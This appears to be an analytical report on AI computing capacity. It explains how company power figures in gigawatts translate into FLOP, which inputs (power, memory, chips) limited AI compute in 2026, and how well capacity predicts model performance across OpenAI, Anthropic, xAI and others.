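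*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, treats the number and the ability of AI researchers separately. In its model, better technology both increases the research that each unit of compute can do and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can perform. Research requires all of its tasks, so extra work on one cannot make up for too little on another. With compute fixed, neither improvement is enough on its own. If AI systems only needed less compute, research would still be limited by the tasks left to humans, while if they only became more capable, the same chips would have to be spread over more work. The model deliberately leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it cannot be used to answer the bottleneck objection.

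*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) divides that objection into four possible shortages:

- Human labour may hold research back if AI systems can do only some parts of it.
- Experimental compute limits how many ideas researchers can test.
- Inference compute limits how much work the AI researchers can do.
- Training compute limits how far a company can turn better methods into more capable models.

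AI researchers, their experiments and large training runs all use the same stock of AI chips. A company that runs a million AI researchers has fewer chips left for their experiments, and a large training run leaves fewer for both. Human researchers are paid from the R&D budget but don't need AI chips to think, so automating their work may increase competition for chips.

The evidence from 2026 does not settle the dispute. The September 2026 review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that diminishing returns to research would probably not prevent an explosion, though it describes the data as limited and the models as stylised. It calls the evidence on compute mixed. The available data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, but it is unclear whether experiments do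 need this. The review also judges that productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

The assumption of fixed compute may not hold, because companies are still adding chips and AI systems could help design better ones. The September review cites work by Davidson and colleagues in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can trigger an explosion, even though some tasks remain hard to automate. In that case, automation might ease the compute bottleneck, but only as fast as factories can produce chips.

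Scale-dependent innovations can be evidence for or against an explosion. If half of past software progress depended on larger runs, progress with fixed compute should be slower than the historical rate, which makes an explosion less likely. But Forethought points out that the past is a poorer guide if each level of compute makes different innovations worthwhile. An explosion that began when companies could train with 10^32 FLOP might yield many methods that are useless at 10^27. The evidence weakly favours the first argument for now, because the slower historical rate is measured while the undiscovered methods are speculative.

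Better evidence would have to come from experiments on research itself. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ. A trial could, for example, give similar research teams different compute budgets and compare the improvements they find. But a trial with small budgets might miss innovations that only work at the frontier.

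## How much computing a gigawatt delivers

To convert a company's gigawatts into FLOP, an outsider has to know how much of the capacity is running, which equipment the power figure covers and which chips it powers. Counting contracted capacity as running capacity can inflate an estimate fivefold, and assuming the wrong chip can change it by another factor of about two.

### What a quoted gigawatt may mean

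A company can quote a gigawatt at any stage between a press release and an electricity bill.

| Stage | What exists | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A public plan | Land, money, a power supply |
| Contracted | Signed agreements | Buildings |
| Under construction | Partly finished buildings | A power connection, chips |
| Energised | Halls with power and cooling | Chips |
| Filled | Working chips | Enough work to keep them busy |
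| Drawn | Electricity in use | Nothing |

OpenAI's best-known figure, 10 GW, refers to contracted capacity. OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (29 April 2026) that it had passed its goal of securing 10 GW of US capacity by 2029. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) describes the 10 GW as signed contracts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, OpenAI signed for 3 GW of it in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon. The contracts covered about five times the 1.9 GW of compute that Friar reported for 2025.

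OpenAI was years ahead of its original target for securing 10 GW but a few months behind its revised one. In September 2025 it counted nearly 7 GW and expected to secure the full 10 GW by the end of that year (OpenAI, 2025). It added 3 GW in the 90 days before the April announcement, so its total in late January was about 7 GW, roughly the same as in September.

Contracts can also fall through or overlap. The Decoder reports that OpenAI paused a project in the UK because of energy costs and dropped a site in Norway. OpenAI has a separate agreement to deploy 10 GW of Nvidia systems, with the first phase planned for the second half of 2026. Those systems could go into the data centres already included in the other 10 GW, so adding the two figures would probably count some capacity twice.

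In January 2026 Elon Musk called xAI's Colossus 2 the first gigawatt training cluster in operation. In September Epoch AI estimated its IT power at about 946 MW, or roughly 1.2 GW of facility power once cooling and electrical losses are included. By then the site had probably passed a gigawatt of facility power, but perhaps not of IT power. The September estimate cannot show how much was running in January.

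The International Energy Agency's (IEA) November outlook covers 93 purpose-built AI data centres with an "inferred potential capacity" of 17 GW in September 2026 and about 50 GW when complete, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* puts the figure two years earlier at under 2 GW. For a similar count in April, the IEA (2026) estimated capacity from completed floor space. If the November count uses the same method, the 17 GW may include halls that don't have chips yet.

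Requests for grid connections are a much weaker guide. In Texas, the queue of large users waiting to connect grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, although the state's record peak demand is only 85 GW. Data centres made up about three-quarters of the 63 GW. The IEA expects only a limited and uncertain share of such projects to go ahead.

Even a finished data centre usually draws less than its capacity. The IEA estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 GW, and Tom's Hardware reports a current capacity of 120 GW. If consumption grew by 17% in 2026, as it did in 2025, the average draw would be 65 GW, a little over half of capacity. One reason is that operators fill their halls gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first, as the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve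 rapidly* notes. AI data centres may run closer to their limits than ordinary ones, but their load can swing by half of rated capacity within a second as chips switch between calculating and exchanging data.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI's satellite estimates, described in the first section, are based on how much heat a site's cooling equipment can remove, so they measure the most power the site can support. Operators usually install spare cooling units in case one fails, and counting the spares as working capacity makes an estimate too high. Operators also install cooling equipment before the last chips arrive, so a site can look complete in satellite images while some racks are empty.

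Epoch AI's error range, a factor of 1.4 either way at 80% confidence, puts Colossus 2 between about 680 MW and 1.3 GW of IT power. The site may or may not have passed a gigawatt of IT power, but it is probably not half or twice the estimated size.

Floor space is a less direct guide, because the power that fits into a given area has changed quickly. According to the IEA, a rack of Nvidia's 2020 Ampere chips needed about 13 kW, a rack of the current Blackwell chips needs 130 kW, and a rack of the announced Rubin chips will need 600 kW. An analyst who assumed the wrong generation could be off by a factor of several, though probably by less than these ratios suggest, since denser racks also need more room for power and cooling equipment.

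Neither method covers the whole industry. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the 13 US sites in the database when it launched that November held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. One H100-equivalent is the peak computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The rest of the chips were in places the database did not cover, including many smaller data centres.

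### Facility, IT and server power

A data centre's total power capacity is typically about 1.3 times that of its IT equipment, according to Epoch AI. IT equipment includes network switches and storage as well as the servers that hold the AI chips, so server power is lower still.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives figures for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The rack itself needs 132 kW. Epoch AI adds 10% for other IT equipment and multiplies by 1.35 for cooling and electrical losses, which makes 196 kW per rack. The number of racks that 1 GW can feed therefore depends on what the gigawatt includes:

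| What the 1 GW covers | GB200 racks | Peak speed at 8-bit precision |
|---|---|---|
| Servers only | 7,600 | 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| All IT equipment | 6,900 | 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| The whole facility | 5,100 | 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP/s |

A gigawatt of server power delivers almost 50% more computing than a gigawatt of facility power. For the same reason, a data centre costs more per gigawatt of server power. Epoch AI estimates about $44 billion, compared with about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

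The overhead also differs between sites. The IEA reports that the best large facilities use 1.1 to 1.2 times as much electricity as their IT equipment, and older ones 1.5 to 1.7 times. A 1 GW facility could power about 5,700 GB200 racks at a ratio of 1.2, but only about 4,300 at 1.6. Epoch AI's higher factor for capacity is compatible with the IEA's ratios, which probably reflect average use. A site's maximum capacity has to cover the hottest days, when cooling needs the most power.

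For sites with their own power plants, the plant's capacity is a poor substitute for any of these figures. The IEA calculates that an operator relying on on-site gas has to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs, to keep supply reliable when a generator fails or the load changes. A 1.5 GW gas plant might serve a data centre of only about 1 GW.

### A 10 GW training run

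Epoch AI uses its rack figures to work out how large a training run 10 GW of facility power could support:

10 GW / 196 kW per rack = 51,000 racks

51,000 racks × 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s per rack = 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP/s

1.8 × 10^22 FLOP/s × 30% utilisation × 100 days = 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP

Epoch AI rounds these results to 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s and 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The second figure is about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and it is for a run that uses every chip to train one model for 100 days. A run that used a tenth of the chips for the same time would reach 5 × 10^27 FLOP, about ten times Grok 4's total.

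To show that such a run is possible, Epoch AI imagines a sparse model with 4 trillion active parameters and 2,000 trillion training tokens. That is 50 times as many tokens as Meta disclosed for Llama 4 Scout. Epoch AI expects that companies would use much of this compute for synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and it treats the pure pre-training run as a stress test.

Training leading models has required far less power than the gigawatts in company announcements. Epoch AI assumes that Google's Gemini 2.5 was trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days on TPU v5p chips. From this it calculates that the machines needed between 20 and 200 MW, with a central estimate of 40 MW. These numbers are rough, but even the highest is a fifth of a gigawatt.

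### Why number precision matters

Epoch AI's figure of 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s per rack is for calculations with 8-bit numbers, which are stored as eight binary digits. Training often uses 16-bit numbers, which can represent values more exactly, but a GB200 rack is about half as fast with them. If the 10 GW run used only 16-bit numbers, it would perform 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

Halving the number of bits used to store each number lets a chip move twice as many numbers from memory in the same time. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers also take up less space and use less energy, so designers can fit more of them on a chip. But shorter numbers cause larger rounding errors, which can accumulate over millions of training steps, so developers keep more bits for sensitive quantities. Epoch AI's example uses 8-bit numbers for most calculations but 16-bit numbers for adding up the changes to the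 model's parameters.

Nvidia also quotes speeds with "sparsity", which assume that the chip can skip half of the numbers in certain calculations because they are zero. This doubles the quoted speed again, but ordinary training rarely benefits, and Epoch AI leaves it out. Two estimates of FLOP/s per gigawatt for the same chips can differ fourfold if one uses 16-bit numbers without sparsity and the other uses 8-bit numbers with it.

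This mistake is especially easy to make when comparing old and new chips. Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia AI chips in use at the end of 2024 had a combined peak speed of about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits and needed about 10 GW. The same power could run GB200 racks with a peak of 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 8 bits, which is 4.6 times as fast. With both measured at 16 bits, the improvement is 2.3-fold. The remaining factor of two comes from using shorter numbers, which can still benefit a developer whose training works with them.

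### One gigawatt of Nvidia or Google chips

Two companies with the same power and the same precision can still have different amounts of computing. The first gigawatt of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 400,000 GB200 chips, each with a peak of 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. If these are all of the Ironwood generation, each has a peak of 4.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The totals are

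400,000 × 5 × 10^15 = 2.0 × 10^21 FLOP/s for OpenAI's site

1,000,000 × 4.6 × 10^15 = 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s for Anthropic's TPUs

At 1 GW each, Google's Ironwood chips deliver 2.3 times as much computing. Part of the difference could come from Ironwood's newer manufacturing process, which makes smaller transistors.

The true gap is uncertain because Anthropic's announcement gives only a maximum number of chips, "up to one million", and says the deal was expected to bring "well over a gigawatt" online in 2026. If a million chips need 1.5 GW rather than 1 GW, their advantage over GB200 falls from 2.3-fold to about 1.5-fold.

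A million Ironwood chips may also need more than 1 GW of facility power. At 1 GW, each chip would have 1 kW in total, or about 670 W after subtracting the overheads in Epoch AI's example. Epoch AI's figures for the older TPU v5p imply a peak of about 710 W per chip, including its share of the server. Ironwood is five times as fast and would have to run on slightly less power. An advantage of 1.5 to 2 times therefore seems more plausible than one of 2.3 times.

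A twofold gap in efficiency between chips can persist despite competition, because companies also care about how soon they can get the chips. OpenAI had to commit to Abilene in 2024, when a gigawatt of Ironwood chips may not have been available to it, and a year's delay can hurt a developer more than using chips that are half as efficient.

### A gigawatt in 2025 and in 2030

The IEA finds that the performance per watt of leading AI chips has risen by roughly 30% to 40% a year over the past decade. Whole sites show a similar trend. In Epoch AI's records for single data centres since mid-2024, computing capacity doubled every seven months and IT power every ten, which implies that computing per watt grew by about 43% a year.

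Over five years, these rates add up to a large change:

| Yearly gain in FLOP/s per watt | Computing from 1 GW after five years | Power for Epoch AI's 10 GW run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times as much | 10 GW |
| 20% | 2.5 times | 4.0 GW |
| 30% | 3.7 times | 2.7 GW |
| 40% | 5.4 times | 1.9 GW |

If the past trend continues, a forecaster who assumes that a gigawatt of new chips will deliver no more computing in 2030 than in 2025 will therefore underestimate the 2030 figure by a factor of about four or five. The IEA warns that the gains are gradually slowing, so the table includes a rate of 20%. Even at that rate, the error would be larger than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's satellite estimates.

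Chips do not become more efficient after they are installed, however. Suppose a company fills 1 GW of data-centre capacity with new chips in 2025 and another 1 GW in 2030, and new chips become 35% more efficient each year. The second gigawatt delivers 4.5 times as much computing as the first, so the company has 5.5 times its original computing on twice the power. If it also replaced the old chips in 2030, it would have 9 times its original computing. Companies' power figures do not show how often they replace their machines.

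### Memory and networks

Peak FLOP/s measures how fast chips can calculate once they have the numbers they need. Delivering those numbers can take longer than the arithmetic, especially in inference. To generate a token, a model has to read its parameters from memory, and at 8 bits each parameter takes up one byte. A GB200 rack can perform 3.6 × 10^17 operations per second but can read only 5.76 × 10^14 bytes per second, so it has to perform

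3.6 × 10^17 / 5.76 × 10^14 = 625 operations per byte

to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Each parameter needs only about two operations per token. The rack would therefore have to process more than 300 tokens at once, typically from different users, to come close to its peak. For a single user, it would run at about 0.3% of its peak speed, however many watts feed it.

Sparse models make this harder. If a model has 18 times as many parameters as it uses per token, as in Epoch AI's example, each parameter is used for only one token in 18 on average. The rack would then need to process more than 5,000 tokens at once to stay busy. Extra memory bandwidth can therefore increase the number of answers from a gigawatt even when FLOP/s per watt stays the same.

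Memory size also matters, because long conversations and large models take up more memory, and a chip that runs out has to handle fewer requests at once. According to the IEA, leading AI chip systems had less than 150 gigabytes of memory in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Faster arithmetic circuits don't reduce the energy used to move data, which the IEA finds is a growing share of the energy AI systems use, particularly in large training clusters.

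Networks determine whether several sites can train one model. In the simplest method, each site processes part of a batch of training text and calculates how the parameters should change. The sites then combine their results, update the model and begin the next batch. Larger batches would make these exchanges less frequent, but beyond a certain size extra text in a batch adds little. For its 10 GW run, Epoch AI estimates a useful batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, which means about 1.8 million updates in 100 days, or one every 4.8 seconds.

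Epoch AI spreads the run over 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters in total, so each exchange involves about 1.15 × 10^15 bits. The time this takes depends on the link:

| Link between sites | Speed | Time to send one update |
|---|---|---|
| Business internet connection | 10 billion bits per second | 32 hours |
| MAREA, a transatlantic cable | 200 trillion bits per second | 5.8 seconds |
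| Epoch AI's planned network | 6,000 trillion bits per second | 0.19 seconds |

The run would be impossible over an ordinary internet connection. With a link like MAREA, the exchange would take longer than the calculation, and training could take more than twice as long. Epoch AI's network would add at most about 5% to the training time. The network would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, although that estimate leaves out the difficulty of getting permits across many states.

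Distance alone is therefore no reason to exclude a remote site from a company's training capacity. Unconnected sites, however, can't train one large model in this way. They would be more useful for inference and for the parts of reinforcement learning in which many copies of a model attempt tasks separately. If Anthropic's million TPUs are at several sites, whether they can train one model together also depends on the connections between those sites, which can't be determined from the number of gigawatts.

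### When power is a good measure

For identical machines, the computing a company can run is limited by whichever of two inputs is scarcer:

computing = the smaller of (IT power × FLOP/s per watt) and (chips × FLOP/s per chip)

Suppose a company has 2 GW of IT power but only enough chips to use 1.2 GW. Its power figure overstates its computing by two-thirds, and another gigawatt of power would add no computing until more chips arrived. If the company has enough chips for 2 GW but only 1.2 GW of power, the power figure is accurate, because the company will use all of it. An outsider could then estimate the company's computing from its power and the type of chip.

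Scarce power also gives companies a reason to replace old machines with more efficient ones, which do more computing with the same power. When chips are scarce, it makes more sense to keep old machines running alongside new ones. In either case, available power limits how much a company can run, and that limit is visible in advance because data centres take a long time to build. Epoch AI found that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power.

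### Which input was scarcest in 2026

The case for power rests largely on waiting times. The IEA reports that grid connections can take five to ten years in many places, gas turbines around five years, and transformers two to three. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would probably build larger clusters if it could get the energy. Tom's Hardware, reporting on the IEA's November outlook, calls power grids the real bottleneck, noting that transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as some large data centres.

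Epoch AI doubts that power will slow AI much, because companies can spread a training run over several smaller sites. Finding 300 MW near an existing power plant is easier than finding 10 GW in one place. Epoch also cites Norris and colleagues, who found that the US grid could supply 76 GW to new data centres if those centres reduced their load for 22 hours a year. Enough power may therefore exist, though a company still needs permits and equipment at each site.

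Electricity costs little compared with computing hardware, which gives companies a further reason to bypass the grid. A GB200 rack costs about $3 million. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it at full power for a year takes about $137,000 of electricity, including cooling. Doubling the price of power would add less than 5% of the rack's price each year. An AI company can therefore afford expensive power if it arrives sooner, although turbine shortages limit how much on-site generation it can buy. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply only 15 to 27 GW of data-centre power by 2030.

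AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks' in late 2025. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. The IEA already expects growth close to that limit, so there would be little spare memory for much faster expansion even if grids could connect every new data centre immediately.

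Advanced packaging, the final stage of making a chip, was a constraint in 2025. In its November outlook, quoted by Asianet Newsable, the IEA again lists packaging as a constraint, along with memory and power equipment, and expects all three shortages to last for years. There are no price or capacity figures for packaging comparable to those for memory in the evidence, so it is harder to judge how much packaging limits production. War in the Middle East has added another risk by disrupting the supply of helium, which chip factories use for cooling. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium before the conflict.

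Memory was probably the tightest limit on new computing worldwide in 2026, though power was the tighter limit at many sites. A memory shortage can end sooner than a power shortage, because a new chip factory takes about two years to start production and a grid connection can take more than twice as long. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Until it ends, added gigawatts will probably overstate added computing wherever data halls are ready before their chips. If memory production catches up and grid delays persist, power will become a better measure of computing from about 2028, provided analysts adjust for more efficient chips.

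## How well a company's power capacity tracks its models

Even an exact figure for a company's computing capacity would not show how much of it went into the company's best model, because the same chips also run experiments and serve customers. A rival may even be using some of the chips for its own models. Whether power tracks model quality should therefore be checked against the historical record, both over time and between companies.

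### Where the computing goes

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-documented case. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors. They listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes research compute $2 billion for 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separated training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of R&D compute.

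It then estimated what the final training runs cost. A final run is the one that produces the version a company releases. The most expensive was for GPT-4.5, which probably took 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 per chip-hour ≈ $390 million

All of OpenAI's final runs together came to about $480 million.

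| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

If spending was proportional to power, only about 70 MW of each gigawatt OpenAI rented went into the final training of its models. Final training's true share of the computation was probably higher. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to find a bug. The investor documents also included projections for the last quarter of the year.

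To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu compared it with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had just disclosed their R&D compute spending in order to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI. A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and much of MiniMax's figure depends on a rough estimate for a single video model. Still, if the share spent on final runs can differ twofold between companies, that is enough to cancel out a twofold difference in power capacity.

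The split between R&D and inference changes too. R&D took nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates the split from the accounts in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing. Of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at least 66% went to training, research and internal use, up from at least 51% a year earlier. Serving paying customers took at most 27%, down from 44%. Anthropic reserved this much for itself even though it says customers wanted more computing than it had. The filing gives no figures in gigawatts and does not separate final training runs from experiments.

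### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's two main releases of 2025 show that a company's power capacity and the size of its training runs can diverge. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released early in the year, but was better at many tasks, including coding and search. Each earlier whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so the comparison is an inference, though Epoch AI considers it very likely to be correct.

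Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then the techniques behind reasoning models made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training. For a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, tripling pre-training costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million. Epoch AI roughly estimates that early reasoning training brought a tenfold gain. On that estimate, a developer could match the old performance with $20 million of pre-training, for $22 million in total instead of $202 million.

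OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company didn't have enough time. A larger model takes longer to attempt each practice task, so every experiment costs more, and scaling up post-training also requires tasks that take months to design. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had been expecting a "GPT-5" since late 2023. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, although Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

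In the same year, OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled and its R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion, even though the final training run for its flagship model shrank. The extra chips may have been used for the experiments that made GPT-5 possible, and Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's total development probably took more compute than GPT-4.5's. Power can therefore still be defended as a measure, but of how much research a company can do, and research has less predictable results than a larger training run.

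In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models from OpenAI and other companies used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly beat the best models from competing laboratories.

Epoch AI expected this period to end soon. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training spending of $2 million would reach $200 million in eight months, and tripling it would then cost as much as tripling pre-training. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5, but acknowledged that shortages of good text or practice tasks could prove it wrong.

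### Owners and tenants

A company's announced gigawatts may belong to someone else, or serve someone else. Epoch AI records an owner and a user for most of the sites it tracks. At the end of May 2026, five of the largest looked like this:

| Site | Owner | User | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 760,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 690,000 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | xAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 560,000 |
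| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 510,000 |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceX | Anthropic | 280,000 |

xAI built Colossus 1 and used it for its Grok models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of it, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX therefore owned about 840,000 H100-equivalents at the two sites, but its own models could use 560,000 at most, and they shared those with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes coding software. Anthropic was the only listed user of 1.35 million H100-equivalents at four sites and owned none of the four.

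Matching a data centre's power to a company's models requires knowing who used the site and when. Epoch AI's table lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in its rows for 2024, when xAI was using the site. An analyst who relied on those rows would attribute to Claude the chips that xAI was using for Grok.

Parent companies cause a similar problem, because their AI divisions use only part of their computing capacity. Google owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, used about 1.6 million. Meta owned about 2.3 million and used many of them to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. Its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, used about 1 million.

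By contrast, OpenAI's 1.9 GW understates the power capacity used for its models. Microsoft runs those models for its own customers on its own machines, which the figure presumably leaves out. Epoch AI thinks including them might add 25% to OpenAI's total.

Contracts for future capacity are an even weaker guide to a company's present models. Anthropic has committed $417 billion to computing and infrastructure since the end of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and must make many of the payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Leases it had signed but not yet begun rose from about $50 billion in December to $321 billion in June. The company also plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), so its owned and rented capacity will become harder to tell apart.

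### One site or several

Anthropic's chips are in many places, so how useful its total power capacity is for training depends partly on whether one run can span several sites. The 10 GW plan in the previous section suggests that it can, but practice so far is more modest. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

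Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can get enough power for it. Long-distance links add points of failure and make it more complicated to save and restart a run. A company with one campus can also adopt any new training method, including those that need constant communication between chips and may not work over long cables. Epoch AI therefore expects most individual sites to reach up to about a gigawatt, and companies to prefer networks of sites above 10 GW.

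So far, a single site has usually been large enough for a training run. GPT-4.5 needed at most 100,000 H100s, and Abilene had five times that many H100-equivalents by May 2026. The world's largest site gives a company an advantage in pre-training only if the company wants a run too big for its rivals' sites. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over separate sites, so a company's total fleet matters more for it than its largest site.

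### OpenAI's power and scores from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its power capacity over several years. Friar gave the figures as evidence that revenue follows compute, and did not claim that model quality does. Epoch AI treats them as year-end capacity and has checked the last one against reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At plausible prices per chip-hour, that would buy roughly as much computing as the capacity figure implies. The table shows the figures alongside OpenAI's best ECI score at the end of each year.

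| End of | Power | H100-equivalents | Annualised revenue | Best ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | $2 billion | 125.8 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | $6 billion | 142.7 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | over $20 billion | 154.7 |

The score has a correlation of 0.994 with the logarithm of power, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. But it correlates about as strongly with the calendar year (0.995) and the logarithm of revenue (0.992). Any two quantities that rise steadily over the same three years will correlate almost perfectly, whether one causes the other, something else causes both, or they are unrelated.

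Comparing yearly changes is a harder test, because a shared upward trend no longer guarantees a match. Computing capacity grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025, while the score rose by 16.9 points and then by 12.0, so the larger increase in computing came with the smaller gain in score. Two changes are far too few to show a negative relationship, but they don't support a positive one.

The 2024 gain came from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which took 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and that the reasoning training added between 1% and 30% to that. This would put o1's total at about half to three times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Comparing GPT-4 with Grok 4 gives a generous rate of 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in training compute. Even at that rate, three times the compute would add only about 7 points. The other 10 or so must have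 come from better methods and data, and from the longer answers that reasoning models write.

Extra capacity may have helped OpenAI discover those methods, since most of its R&D compute went to experiments and similar work, but three data points are too few to show how much it helped. A year in which capacity stayed flat would be more informative, because any progress would have to come from something other than added capacity, but OpenAI has had no such year since 2023.

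Better models probably also help companies get more power. Friar describes a cycle in which stronger models attract users, users bring revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. Anthropic followed that order in 2026. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, with strong demand for coding models, and in April it signed deals with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts. An analyst who saw only the total capacity might mistake the added power for the cause of the better models.

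Even the link between compute and revenue changes over time. Anthropic earned $0.40 for every dollar it spent on compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. One reason such ratios change, as Friar (2026) acknowledges in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, is that better software makes the same hardware more productive.

### Comparing developers

Comparing companies at a single date avoids the problem of shared trends. xAI has the most striking mismatch between power capacity and model performance. Epoch AI ranked its Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, yet xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

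That comparison is unfair to power as a measure, because it sets one site against a whole company. Epoch AI's estimates of total computing in December 2025 give a different picture:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
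| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Anthropic had about twice as much computing capacity as xAI even before it rented Colossus 1, so Claude's lead over Grok is what one would expect from the companies' total capacity.

OpenAI probably had nearly 50% more computing power than Anthropic, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index at the end of September. Google DeepMind probably had more than Anthropic too, but in May 2026 Epoch AI judged it behind both Anthropic and OpenAI in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software over many steps. Meta's laboratory had about a million H100-equivalents and was still spending heavily to catch up.

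The ranges for the first four developers overlap so much that their true order could be different. Estimates of Anthropic's size relative to OpenAI show how uncertain these totals are. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, or about 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year, but the memo came from a rival and so isn't a neutral source.

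### DeepSeek and open models

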